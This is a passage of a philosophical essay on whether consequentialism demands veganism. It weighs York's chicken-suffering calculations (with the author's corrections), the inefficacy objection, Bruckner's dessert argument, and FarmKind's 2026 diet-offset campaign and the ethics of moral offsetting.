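The graduate who stays in philosophy leaves some people without help, but she doesn't hurt them. Someone who buys a factory-farmed chicken seems to do something worse, because she pays a company to treat an animal horribly. The demandingness objection is mostly about how much we have to do for others. Few people who raise it think the duty not to hurt others stops applying when it is inconvenient. So a critic who thinks the donor can keep $40,000 to finish her novel may still have to tell her to stop eating chicken.

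A maximising consequentialist sees no intrinsic moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If a bird suffers for fifteen hours, the outcome is equally bad whether the donor paid for the suffering or refused to pay to prevent it. On this view, diet is one more case in which a small pleasure competes with somebody else's larger interest, and the right choice is the one with the best overall outcome.

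### One bird

Kyle York, who used the village guard example to argue that ordinary morality can be very demanding, attempts the calculation in *Can Vegans Eat Dessert?*, a 2026 article in the journal *Utilitas*. York applies the philosopher Michael Huemer's principle that it is wrong to inflict a great deal of suffering on others for relatively minor benefits to yourself. This requires knowing how much the chicken suffers and how much the person eating it gains.

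| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A broiler chicken's life of six weeks | 60,480 |
| Divided by 33, because a chicken's welfare range is at least 1/33 of a human's | 1,832 |
| Multiplied by 0.76, the fall in production for each pound of chicken people give up | 1,392 |
| Less a third, for sleep | 928 |

A welfare range measures how good or bad life can get for an animal. The figure of 0.76, from the food economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, is below 1 because when some people stop buying chicken, the price falls and others buy more. York concludes that each chicken eaten causes the equivalent of about 15.5 hours of human suffering.

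To estimate the benefit to the diner, York supposes that a meal gives twenty minutes of pleasure and that meat makes it a quarter more pleasant than a vegan substitute would. Meat therefore adds the equivalent of five minutes of pleasure per meal, or twenty minutes if one bird makes four meals. The suffering is therefore about 46 times the extra pleasure. Even someone who gave her own interests ten times their impartial weight couldn't justify the purchase.

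York counts every waking minute of the bird's life as suffering, which may be too pessimistic, and the welfare range is a rough guess. But even if chickens suffered only a tenth as much as York supposes, each bird would still endure an hour and a half of suffering for twenty minutes of pleasure. The United States slaughters nine billion chickens a year, about 27 for each American. On York's figures, the average American's chickens endure the equivalent of 420 hours of suffering a year and give nine hours of pleasure.

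### One shopper

All this assumes that farms raise fewer birds when one person stops buying them. Many philosophers doubt it. Their *inefficacy objection* is that the chicken in the shop is already dead, and that the industry is too large to respond to a single customer. Kahn, in *Veganism, Animal Welfare, and Causal Impotence*, imagines buying fourteen chicken breasts every fortnight from Walmart. If he stopped, the change would be lost in the ordinary variation in the store's orders, and no farmer would learn of it.

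The usual reply appeals to expected value, which is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose farms cut production by 100,000 birds each time sales fall by 100,000. A shopper who gives up one chicken has one chance in 100,000 of triggering a cut. Her decision will probably achieve nothing, but on average it spares one bird.

Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, show how this can fail. Suppose a shop sells about 9,750 chickens a month and orders 10,000, in lots of 500. It tolerates some waste, so it will cut its order only if sales drop below 9,500. If sales always stay between 9,600 and 9,900, one shopper has no chance of changing the order. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance of a shock that makes any level of sales equally likely, her chance is one in 50,000, and she spares a hundredth of a bird on average. Wholesalers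 and processors leave similar margins, and the slack may accumulate along the chain. Barrett and Raskoff add that Norwood and Lusk's 0.76 describes the effect of large numbers of people buying less. York uses it for a single buyer, but Norwood has said that "for all practical purposes, expected effects are impossible to determine".

On York's figures, the argument against buying the chicken holds even if purchases have only a small effect on production. Without the market adjustment, each bird that a farm doesn't raise spares the equivalent of 1,222 minutes of suffering. If each purchase adds only a hundredth of a bird to production on average, the expected suffering is twelve minutes, which is less than the twenty minutes of pleasure, so the maximiser should buy the chicken. The purchase does more harm than good only if farms raise at least one fewer bird for every sixty that shoppers decline.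 The average American eats about 1,080 chickens over forty years. If she gave them up, she would need to reduce production by only eighteen birds over that time to outweigh her lost pleasure.

I would expect a permanent change to do at least that much, since shops base their forecasts on past sales and her absence would lower those sales, but nobody has measured the effect. Kahn thinks we have no reasonable grounds to expect it, particularly in places like China, where demand for meat is growing. Budolfson even argues that one person's meat-eating may have positive expected effects on welfare. If either is right, maximising consequentialism gives her no welfare-based reason to abstain.

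So the theory that critics usually find too demanding might require less of people here than its rivals do. Nobis (2002), in *Vegetarianism and Virtue*, asks whether consequentialism demands too little about diet. Barrett and Raskoff illustrate the worry by imagining supply chains so exact that every purchase makes a difference, which leads conscientious people to go vegan. The factory farmers, close to ruin, deliberately put slack back into the supply chains. Vegans as a group still spare as many animals as before, but none of them makes a difference alone, so by the maximiser's reasoning they may all go back to eating chicken.

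Barrett and Raskoff think nobody should be able to cancel a duty in this way. They compare people who eat meat to passengers who don't pay their bus fare. One fare makes no difference to the bus company, but the passenger is free riding on everyone who pays. Similarly, vegans together greatly reduce suffering, and a person who recognises the importance of this but leaves the work to others is treating herself as an exception. People who don't care about animals aren't exempt either, because callousness doesn't normally cancel a duty.

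Most moral theories can accept a rule against free riding, but Barrett and Raskoff concede that maximising consequentialism can't, because paying a bus fare that makes no difference wastes money. Their argument therefore supports a duty to go vegan without supporting maximising consequentialism. It is also stronger for bus fares than for veganism. A passenger who doesn't pay gets a ride from other people's fares, while a meat-eater gets nothing from vegans except an outcome that she values, or ought to value. Many people would call her failure to join in ungenerous rather than unfair.

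*The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes the weaker conclusion that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. It might be supererogatory, a sign of virtue, or a way of fulfilling an *imperfect duty*, which leaves people some freedom over when and how to act on it. Schwarz thinks the replies to the inefficacy objection support this view better than they support an outright duty.

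Schwarz's view that abstaining is good but optional suits someone who is unsure whether her purchases have any effect. If they probably have none, abstaining is more like joining a worthwhile campaign than like refraining from harming someone, and most people think we may choose which campaigns to join. But if her purchases do make birds suffer, "good but optional" is too weak, just as it would be too weak a description of not kicking a dog. A maximiser can't accept Schwarz's view in either case, because maximising consequentialism doesn't allow for optional good deeds.

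### The case against pudding

In *The Vegan's Dilemma*, the American philosopher Donald Bruckner (2020) argues that arguments for veganism prove too much. He takes the common argument to be that we mustn't support a practice that does massive harm when a suitable alternative does less. But growing crops also does harm. Steven Davis, who started much of the discussion, remembered from his childhood on a farm that the machinery injured or killed mice, gophers and pheasants every time his family worked the fields. Farmers also poison rodents and insects. A person who must choose the least harmful alternative should therefore eat only as much as she needs, from the crops that use the least land. Sugar, spices and oil all need extra land, and making alcohol takes about 54 million acres of cropland worldwide. Bruckner concludes that by the vegan's own reasoning "eating dessert is forbidden by morality",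 and he extends the point to many other modern practices. He describes this as a kind of demandingness objection.

The reasoning can even count against veganism. Someone who wants to do the least harm should perhaps eat roadkill, food from supermarket bins, or the occasional large pasture-raised animal. *Permissible Purchasing, Obligatory Abstention* (2026) defends strict vegans against "new omnivores", who argue that concern for animals makes strict veganism impermissible.

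York points out that the duty to minimise harm ignores benefits. Suppose one practice does 50 units of harm and 100 of good, and another does 49 of harm and only 40 of good. The rule prefers the second if 40 is enough to make it a suitable alternative, which seems perverse. Maximising consequentialism prefers the first, so Bruckner's charge doesn't apply to it automatically. A maximiser may eat dessert if the pleasure outweighs the harm and she has nothing better to do with the money. (The second condition is the harder one, since a glass of wine may cost as much as a $6 bed net.)

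To find out whether the pleasure outweighs the harm, York compares two vegan meals of 500 calories. One is rice, walnuts, tomatoes and soybeans with a few greens, and the other is a chocolate mousse with a glass of wine. York estimates that the first takes 0.00005 acres to grow and the second 0.00011, and counts ten field mice killed per acre each year. Machines kill half of them quickly, and poison kills the rest over about five days. After dividing by 33 again, York finds that the extra harm to mice from choosing the treat is equivalent to only four seconds of human suffering.

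Insects make much more difference. York assumes 4 million per acre, the lowest of several estimates that run up to 425 million. American figures suggest that farmers treat about 31 per cent of cropland with insecticide. If the treatment kills three-quarters of the insects there, 930,000 die on an average acre. York assumes that each takes four hours to die, and that an insect's welfare range is 1/10,000 of a human's, a figure that allows for the chance that insects feel nothing. On these assumptions, choosing the mousse and wine causes the equivalent of thirteen extra minutes of human suffering. York then assumes that a minute of poisoning is 100 times as bad as a minute of eating the treat is pleasant. The harm is therefore equivalent to losing 1,300 minutes of that pleasure, and the treat provides only twenty, so Huemer's principle forbids the treat as well as the chicken.

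### Checking the sums

Several of these figures are ten times too high. If 930,000 insects die per acre, a meal that uses 0.00005 acres of land kills about 47 insects, but York gives 465. The treat kills about 102, but York gives 1,023. Correcting the decimal point reduces the extra suffering from thirteen minutes to just over one.

A second mistake leads York to underestimate some of the harm. York works out each meal's land by averaging the yields of its ingredients, but the ingredient with the lowest yield takes up most of the land. Dark chocolate provides only 0.3 million calories per acre, compared with 8 million for soybeans. If half the treat's calories come from the mousse, and a third of those from chocolate, the chocolate alone needs 0.00028 acres, more than twice York's estimate for the whole treat. Calculating the land for each ingredient and adding the results gives 0.00036 acres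 for the treat and 0.00006 for the plain meal. On these figures, the treat causes about seven extra minutes of suffering, roughly half of York's estimate.

York's calculation for the chicken needs more correction, because it also includes deaths from growing the feed. York says that a five-pound broiler eats at least 500 pounds of feed. According to the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*, a bird of that weight in 2000 ate 1.95 pounds of feed for each pound it weighed, or about ten pounds in all. SARE's *Tracking Broiler Flock Performance* (2023), a guide for small producers, gives 2 to 2.5 pounds of feed for each pound gained, or up to 12.5 pounds in all. York also counts every insect on the land that grows the feed as killed, although the earlier step assumed that only 23 per cent died. Finally, York divides 43,200 hours of suffering by 80 minutes of pleasure and gets 540, but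 with both in minutes the answer is 32,400.

The table uses the weight from Scheffler's prerogative, set just high enough to justify the purchase. I kept York's other assumptions, including the factor of 100 for poisoning.

| | York | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra insects killed for the treat | 558 | 280 |
| Extra suffering for the treat | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Weight needed to justify the treat | 65 | 35 |
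| Feed per chicken | 500 pounds | 10 pounds |
| Insects killed for the feed | 280,000 | 1,300 |
| Suffering caused by growing the feed | 108 hours | 33 minutes |
| Weight needed to justify the chicken | 590 | 210 |

York's main conclusion still holds. The chicken is much harder to justify than the treat, though by a factor of six instead of nine. The conclusion also looks stronger than the table suggests, because York applies the factor of 100 to poisoned insects and mice but not to the chicken. Without that factor, the chicken needs a weight of 48 and the treat needs no extra weight, because seven minutes of suffering is less than twenty minutes of pleasure. The gap is then well over a hundred to one, and it would be the same if the factor were applied to both.

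The factor matters more if we compare whole diets. Suppose someone has mousse and wine every evening. With York's factor, a year of this does more than twice as much harm as the average American does by eating 27 chickens, so a person willing to give up only one should give up the mousse. Without the factor, eating the chickens does ten times as much harm as eating the mousse. York's assumption about poisoning implies that chocolate is worse than chicken, at least for people who eat dessert every day. Hardly any vegan campaigner would say that, and I think they are right.

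The figures for crops are also much less certain than those for the bird. The treated share of 31 per cent comes from American crops, and cocoa grows elsewhere. The number of insects could be 100 times higher than York assumes, and some researchers would put their capacity to suffer far lower. Jarvis-Campbell (2025), in *Is Veganism Not Good Enough?*, mentions evidence that many mice killed around harvest would have died soon anyway, though he warns against generalising from it. An insect that escapes the poison will also soon die of cold, hunger or a predator, perhaps just as painfully, so only the difference between the two deaths should count. The chicken, by contrast, exists only because farms breed it to be eaten, and it accounts for 928 of the 961 minutes of suffering in the corrected figure.

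### York's two ways out

York offers vegans two replies to Bruckner. The first is to narrow Huemer's principle so that it forbids causing great suffering only when the benefits are *extremely* minor by comparison. Replacing chicken with a good substitute means losing very little pleasure and prevents a great deal of suffering. Giving up desserts, wine, spices and most restaurants would be a larger sacrifice and prevent less suffering. The narrower principle can therefore forbid the chicken but permit the mousse.

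To say that the mousse is actually permissible, vegans also need a permission to favour themselves. On the corrected figures, that permission must have a weight between 35 and 210, and it isn't obvious why it should. The novelist discussed earlier needed a weight of more than 220 to keep money that would otherwise have saved children. If that weight also applied to causing harm, she could eat the chicken too. Moderates therefore have to give people less freedom to harm than to refuse help, as they did to protect the rich uncle.

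But that makes the mousse harder to defend. York imagines someone who tortures a bee for ten minutes before every meal to extract a chemical that improves the flavour. Nobody would call it too demanding to forbid this, though it might well be too demanding to make her skip a treat and donate the money to spare a bee ten minutes of pain. York admits that buying the mousse looks more like torturing the bee than failing to donate. The buyer also can't say that the insects' deaths are only a side effect, because farmers spray in order to kill them.

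The bee's torturer knows that she is causing pain, while a person who buys chocolate has only a small chance of affecting how much land anyone sprays. But a person who buys a chicken can say much the same. Anyone who defends buying chocolate this way has to explain why the inefficacy objection works for cocoa and fails for poultry. The best explanation is probably that much less is at stake with cocoa. Even a small chance of sparing a bird 1,222 minutes of suffering is worth more than the pleasure of eating it. The same chance of sparing 280 insects is worth almost nothing unless York's factor of 100 is right.

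York's second way out is to accept the demand. York thinks "it asks too much" is a weak objection to giving up dessert on its own, because by common sense, people must sometimes do far more, like the guard who must blow her horn to save the village. A vegan could say that people ought to give up dessert but that most have a good excuse for not doing so, since they grew up with these foods and can hardly imagine an ordinary life without them.

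The guard's duty doesn't show that giving up cake is a common-sense duty too. She risks her life because her neighbours will die if she runs. Someone who refuses cake gives up a small pleasure, hundreds of times a year, for insects that may not feel anything. Bruckner's conclusion may be hard to believe because each refusal does so little good, or because we doubt that it does any, and neither is an objection about demandingness. A maximiser can share both doubts, but she would have to give up the cake if better evidence about insects showed that the harm was large.

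### Cheap food

Jarvis-Campbell answers Bruckner differently, by asking whether the harm from crops is *necessary*. He counts a harm as morally necessary if it serves an end that is worth the harm and can't be achieved with less harm. Kicking a cat for fun is unnecessary because the fun isn't worth the harm. The harm from large-scale farming with pesticides and heavy machinery might be necessary, because nothing else can currently provide cheap food for large numbers of people. Vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked layers, kill very few animals but cost too much. In 2022, 11.5 per cent of Americans lived in poverty, and more expensive food would have made their lives much worse.

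He doesn't think the same argument can justify factory farming. Chickens eat crops, so cheap chicken depends on cheap crops, and raising the chickens adds further harm. If the aim is cheap food, people can eat the plants and avoid that harm. About 67 per cent of the calories in American crops go to feeding animals, so there are plenty of crops to spare.

This is a good defence of cheap bread and beans but a poor one of mousse and wine, because cheap food for the poor doesn't require anybody to grow cocoa and grapes for dessert. Jarvis-Campbell's reply to the factory farmer, that the additional harm serves no necessary end, applies equally well to dessert. So his argument answers the charge that vegans mustn't eat at all, but it doesn't defend most of the items on Bruckner's list.

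Jarvis-Campbell has difficulty justifying what well-off shoppers buy, even when it is bread. He compares them to rich people who buy a cheap, dirty car when they could easily afford a clean one. If the cheap model's emissions kill ten people a year but thousands of poor families depend on it, the factory may be justified, although the rich buyers don't need its cars. He suggests two reasons why the comparison may not show that well-off shoppers act wrongly. The risk of harm from one person's groceries may be too small to matter. Their custom may also help to keep prices low for everyone, and they can give whatever they save on food to a charity that fights factory farming. He accepts that better evidence could overturn these reasons.

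### Changing a diet

York counts the loss from giving up chicken as five minutes of pleasure a meal. For some people that is about right, or even too high, since they like the substitutes just as much. Others lose much more. A parent who works shifts and cooks for a child with allergies may find a vegan diet a heavy burden, while a student with a cheap Indian restaurant nearby may barely notice the change. *Change my mind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who has given nutritional help to vegans and vegetarians, points out that people differ greatly in digestion, taste, time, money and cooking ability, and argues that most people's best diet would include small amounts of animal products. Popa (2026), in *Dietary Choices*, treats choosing a diet as a problem with several aims, and urges people to state their assumptions and trade-offs openly.

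Studies of people who are already vegan are a poor guide to this, as are committed vegans' accounts of how easy it is, because those who felt ill or couldn't manage will mostly have stopped. The best comparison in this report is with the people who promised a tenth of their income, fewer than a third of whom were still recording gifts after five years. They could keep their commitment with one bank transfer, while a vegan has to keep hers several times a day, often in front of friends and relatives who are eating something else. It would be surprising if a much larger share of people stayed vegan, though the habit can become easier once the cupboard is full of different food.

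Maximisers must consider this when deciding what to recommend. York thinks it may be best to campaign for the narrower principle even if the stricter one is true, since many people who are told to give up dessert too will change nothing. Jarvis-Campbell makes the same point about telling people to avoid ordinary vegetables, which they may dismiss as "absurdly demanding". The argument also applies to veganism itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in twenty people asked to go vegan does so permanently, while one in four people asked to halve the chicken they eat does so. Among a thousand people, the first request removes fifty people's worth of chicken and the second removes 125.

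Someone who finds veganism too hard can do most of the good by making a much smaller change. Of the chickens, pigs and cows that Americans slaughter each year, about 98 per cent are chickens, because a single cow provides as much meat as hundreds of birds. Beef cattle also spend much of their lives in better conditions than chickens raised for meat. A person who replaced all her chicken with beans, and went on eating a little beef, would spare nearly all the animals that a vegan spares by giving up meat. She shouldn't replace the chicken with more beef, because beef production does a lot of harm to the climate. A maximiser would tell her to give up beef as well if she could do it without lapsing. But a critic who says that she can't reasonably be expected to change her whole way of eating still has to explain why she can't be expected to give up chicken.

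## Paying instead of abstaining

Someone who won't give up chicken could pay for other animals to have better lives. FarmKind, a platform that raises money for six farmed-animal charities, has estimated what this would cost. In January 2026 it ran a campaign called "Forget Veganuary", aimed at the charity Veganuary, which encourages people to go vegan for the month. FarmKind hired three competitive eaters to talk during their usual eating challenges about donating to offset the harm their diets cause. Its website told visitors that even a competitive eater could do at least as much for farm animals as a vegan.

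### From a diet to a sum

FarmKind's online calculator tells people how much to give. FarmKind's *How we estimate the impact of donations and the cost to offset* (2024) explains the method, which has four main steps:

1. Estimate how many animals of each kind a diet requires, from national figures for food supply and the meat, milk or eggs each animal yields. This includes animals that die on the farm.
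2. Estimate what it costs one of the charities to help one animal of that kind.
3. Adjust for how much the help achieves. Chickens raised under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that campaigners press companies to adopt, suffer about half as much as ordinary ones, so a donor must help two for each one eaten.
4. Add a margin for caution, and total the costs.

FarmKind's *Using a diet offset calculator to encourage effective giving for farmed animals* gives the example of a diet that requires 33 chickens, 1.5 pigs and 8 fish a year. To offset the chickens, the eater has to improve the lives of 66 chickens. If that costs 50 cents a bird (an invented price), the total is $33, or $66 with a margin of 100 per cent. Fish cost more to offset: one commenter on the post put the price at $117 for 8.3 fish, or $14 each. Adding this to the $66 for chickens gives $183, before counting pigs,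 cows and eggs. Donaldson (2025), in *Former Veganuary cheerleader quits to run meat-eating campaign*, reports FarmKind's claim that donating £15 a month, roughly $240 a year, does more for animals than giving up meat.

FarmKind acknowledges that these figures are rough. They rely partly on the charities' own data and on judgements about how much suffering a reform prevents. The method also treats the eater as responsible for every animal in her diet, although her purchases may have much less effect on how many animals farms raise. If so, $240 is more than enough. But a charity might also run the same campaigns without her $240, and if she uses averages to estimate the good her gift does, she should also use them to estimate the harm her diet does.

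The price depends heavily on which animals she must help. FarmKind prices each species separately, so donations to help shrimp can't make up for eating chicken. The same commenter guessed that giving everything to the cheapest programme would reduce the annual cost to about $10.

### What the campaign raised

FarmKind expected its provocation to draw coverage from newspapers that usually mock Veganuary. It hoped the coverage would lead to a big television debate in which both sides would agree that factory farming is an atrocity and argue only about what to do. The Telegraph, the Daily Mail and GB News ran the story, but the debate never happened.

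In a review published that month, FarmKind estimated that the campaign had raised between $16,692 and $59,262 by 22 January. The lower figure counts new donors who used the calculator, mentioned a news article or gave an oddly exact sum such as $209. The higher figure counts nearly every new donor with no other known source, some of whom would probably have given anyway. The campaign cost $18,898 in staff time and fees to the eaters. (FarmKind's total of $18,098 is an addition error.) It therefore raised between 88 cents and $3.14 for each dollar spent, not counting later gifts. On the lower estimate, the charities would have received more if FarmKind had given them the money directly.

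FarmKind says it underestimated the risk of setting animal advocates against each other, and didn't consult its funders or recommended charities beforehand. It had told Veganuary about the campaign and its name, but because of an email mix-up, Veganuary didn't see the website before the launch. FarmKind then toned the campaign down, and thinks it lost further coverage as a result.

Veganuary compared the campaign to "deliberately setting a fire and then donating to the fire brigade". It argued that donations relieve some symptoms of factory farming, while eating fewer animal products removes the cause. This is only partly right, since some of the donations support plant-based menus and alternatives to meat, which also reduce demand. The Animal Turn, an animal-studies podcast, accused FarmKind of inviting people to "outsource your conscience". Other critics pointed out that many people would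 see only headlines about a Veganuary champion who had quit to promote eating meat. One called the plan manipulative because FarmKind's founders are both vegans who want Veganuary to succeed.

### A budget for harm

Bruckner, who argued that the usual case for veganism also forbids dessert, says vegans can avoid that conclusion by holding that morality requires people only to keep the total harm they do within some budget, an idea he credits to Budolfson. But then veganism isn't a duty either, because there are many other ways to stay within a budget. A person could eat chicken and make up for it by never flying or by having no children. Bruckner calls this the second horn of the vegan's dilemma.

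Having children uses up a lot of any such budget. Bruckner estimates that someone who has one child is responsible for about 1.35 extra people, if each parent takes half the responsibility for each child and people have 1.7 children on average. But he counts only one grandchild, one great-grandchild and so on, and counting all of them gives about 3.3. If the budget is large enough to let people become parents, it seems to leave a childless person plenty of room to eat chicken.

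A harm budget doesn't distinguish between harms that are hard to avoid and harms done only for fun. A man who cycles to work and has no children could torture a few bees and still do less harm than his neighbours. Most people would say that he shouldn't, however much harm he avoids elsewhere. If we add a rule against causing serious harm for trivial benefits, it will probably again forbid buying chicken, at least if buying it affects how many birds suffer.

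### Helping a different animal

Moral offsetting lets people do harm and make up for it with good, whereas a budget limits the harm they do. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* describes Jeff, who avoided meat for the animals' sake until he worked out that a $200 donation would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat would cause. He would much rather pay, so he starts eating meat and gives an extra $200 a year.

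The animals that Jeff helps are not the ones he harms. Suppose a man drops a brick above a woman's foot. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, distinguish between catching the brick before it lands, paying her hospital bills, and giving money to protect other people's feet. Only the first prevents the harm, and only the second compensates the victim. Jeff's donation is like the third. They compare this kind of offsetting to burning down a house with a family of six inside, then paying for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere. Few people would think the payment makes the arson permissible.

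A defender of Jeff could say that arson is much worse than eating chicken. John and colleagues reply that if a donation can make one wrong permissible, some larger donation should be able to do the same for a very slightly worse wrong. Repeating this step eventually makes arson permissible too, unless offsetting suddenly stops working at some sharp point. They conclude that offsetting never makes a wrong permissible. Their argument isn't decisive, because many moral limits are vague in the same way. People who think it permissible to kill one person to save a million, but not to save two, can't name the exact number at which it becomes permissible.

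Barry and Cullity (2021) think that pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk can sometimes make both permissible. In a later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they imagine a river whose water is toxic to the people living downstream. Meg's motorboat adds toxin, but she runs a machine that takes the same amount out of the same river. Different people may fall ill as a result, but nobody's risk has gone up. Greg also pollutes this river with his boat, but he runs his machine on another one. He has made the people on the first river less safe, and it's hard to see how he can justify this to them by pointing to the people he has helped elsewhere.

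Jeff looks more like Greg. When he buys pork in Britain, he may pay for pigs to suffer on British farms, while part of a donation through FarmKind goes to campaigns about pigs in Brazil. Jeff might answer that the pigs his purchase affects don't exist yet, so no particular pig can complain that he singled it out. But he knows which farms will breed them, and his donation doesn't improve those farms. FarmKind accepts that a donation can't help the particular animals a donor has eaten, and describes it as a form of reparations.

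None of this shows that Jeff's gift is pointless. Foerster distinguishes offsetting the wrongness of an act from offsetting the blame for it, and thinks blame can be offset. If Jeff donated a kidney to a stranger, partly out of concern for the stranger, he might deserve enough praise to outweigh the blame for eating meat, even if eating it was wrong.

### Doing both

A maximising consequentialist doesn't mind which animals benefit. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey discusses a similar view about the climate, Orri Stefánsson's claim that we have stronger reasons to give to the most effective charities than to offset our own emissions. The maximiser's objection to Jeff is that he has a better option. Suppose that his diet does 100 units of harm and gives him 2 units of pleasure, and that his donation prevents 100 units of harm. Ignoring the little that the money would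 have done for him, the totals are:

| What Jeff does | Total |
|---|---|
| Eats meat and gives nothing | −98 |
| Abstains and gives nothing | 0 |
| Eats meat and gives | 2 |
| Abstains and gives | 100 |

Eating meat and giving is far better than doing nothing and, on these figures, slightly better than abstaining and giving nothing. But only abstaining and giving is right, because Jeff could give the $200 whether or not he ate meat. The same point answers a common complaint, made in the forum post *Buying your way out of personal ethics*, that such reasoning would let someone who saves two lives with a donation kill one person for fun. The maximiser replies that the donor should save the two and kill nobody.

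Under maximising consequentialism, no good deed goes beyond what is required, so none can offset anything. The theory already requires a well-off person to give until further gifts would do no more good, and that includes Jeff's $200.

Jeff may say that if he gave up meat, he wouldn't make the extra donation. Foerster explains that maximisers disagree about whether this matters. Possibilists judge an act by whether it belongs to the best set of acts the person could perform, so they think Jeff is wrong to eat meat. Actualists compare what would really happen if he ate meat with what would happen if he didn't, so they think he is permitted to eat it. The actualist view makes Jeff's permission depend on his stinginess. A father who would pay his daughter's school fees only after a weekend's gambling could defend the gambling in the same way. Letting him gamble may be good advice if nothing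 else will get the fees paid, but he could pay them and stay at home.

The position is different for someone who already gives all she can and would have to give less if she went vegan, perhaps because cooking or illness would reduce her paid work. If donating $240 prevents as much harm as a year of abstaining, she should eat meat when going vegan would reduce her giving by more than $240 a year. If the right figure is nearer $10, even a trivial loss of earnings would justify eating meat. Cheap offsets therefore make the theory less demanding about food for a donor at her limit, but not for Jeff, who has plenty of money left.

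### Asking for less

Whether campaigners should tell people to do both is a separate question. Foerster suggests that people who know they won't fulfil all their duties should start with those that achieve the most for the effort, which he calls *moral triaging*. If Jeff finds giving $200 much easier than going vegetarian, he should give first, though he may never get round to going vegetarian. Jeff needn't pretend that giving makes eating meat permissible.

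FarmKind's founders apply similar reasoning to the public. Thom Norman, one of them, used to campaign for veganism on the streets of London. He thinks he could have done more for animals by donating 5 per cent of his salary than by persuading 15 people to go vegan. At £15 a month each, 15 lasting vegans are equivalent to donating £2,700 a year, which is 5 per cent of £54,000. But Norman says that 83 per cent of people who try veganism give up within three months. If only two or three of the 15 lasted, donating 5 per cent of almost any full-time salary would do more. Toni Vernelli, who left Veganuary to work on the campaign, adds that a person can give up only the meat she eats now, while her donations have no such limit.

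The evidence that people find donating easier is fairly good. FarmKind cites research by Rethink Priorities in which people thought changing their diet was much harder than donating and no more effective. It also says that the share of vegans has hardly changed in the United States since 2012 or in Britain since at least 2019. One man commented on FarmKind's review that he now offsets his diet and expects to give about $54,000 over his lifetime, and that he had less than a 5 per cent chance of becoming a lifelong vegan.

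The evidence for telling people to forget veganism is much weaker. According to another commenter, the Rethink Priorities survey found that a plain request for donations was slightly more persuasive than one stressing that people needn't go vegan. A third commenter replied that a provocative message can still raise more if it reaches many more people. That is true, but FarmKind's best result came from a different approach. Over $2.5 million of the $3.35 million it raised in 2025 came from an appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast. Vox's *You feel guilty about eating meat. Can a donation fix your dilemma?* (2025) reports that Patel's appeal stressed how much charities had achieved with little money and only hinted at offsetting.

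FarmKind doubts that one headline would put off anyone seriously considering veganism, but it made no plans to measure this. At $240 a year, the donations it attributes to the campaign would offset between 70 and 250 years of one person's diet. Stopping between 830 and 3,000 people from going vegan for January would therefore have cancelled out the campaign's benefit. FarmKind sets this price high to be cautious, so the real numbers may be larger, but the story reached a large audience through national newspapers and television.
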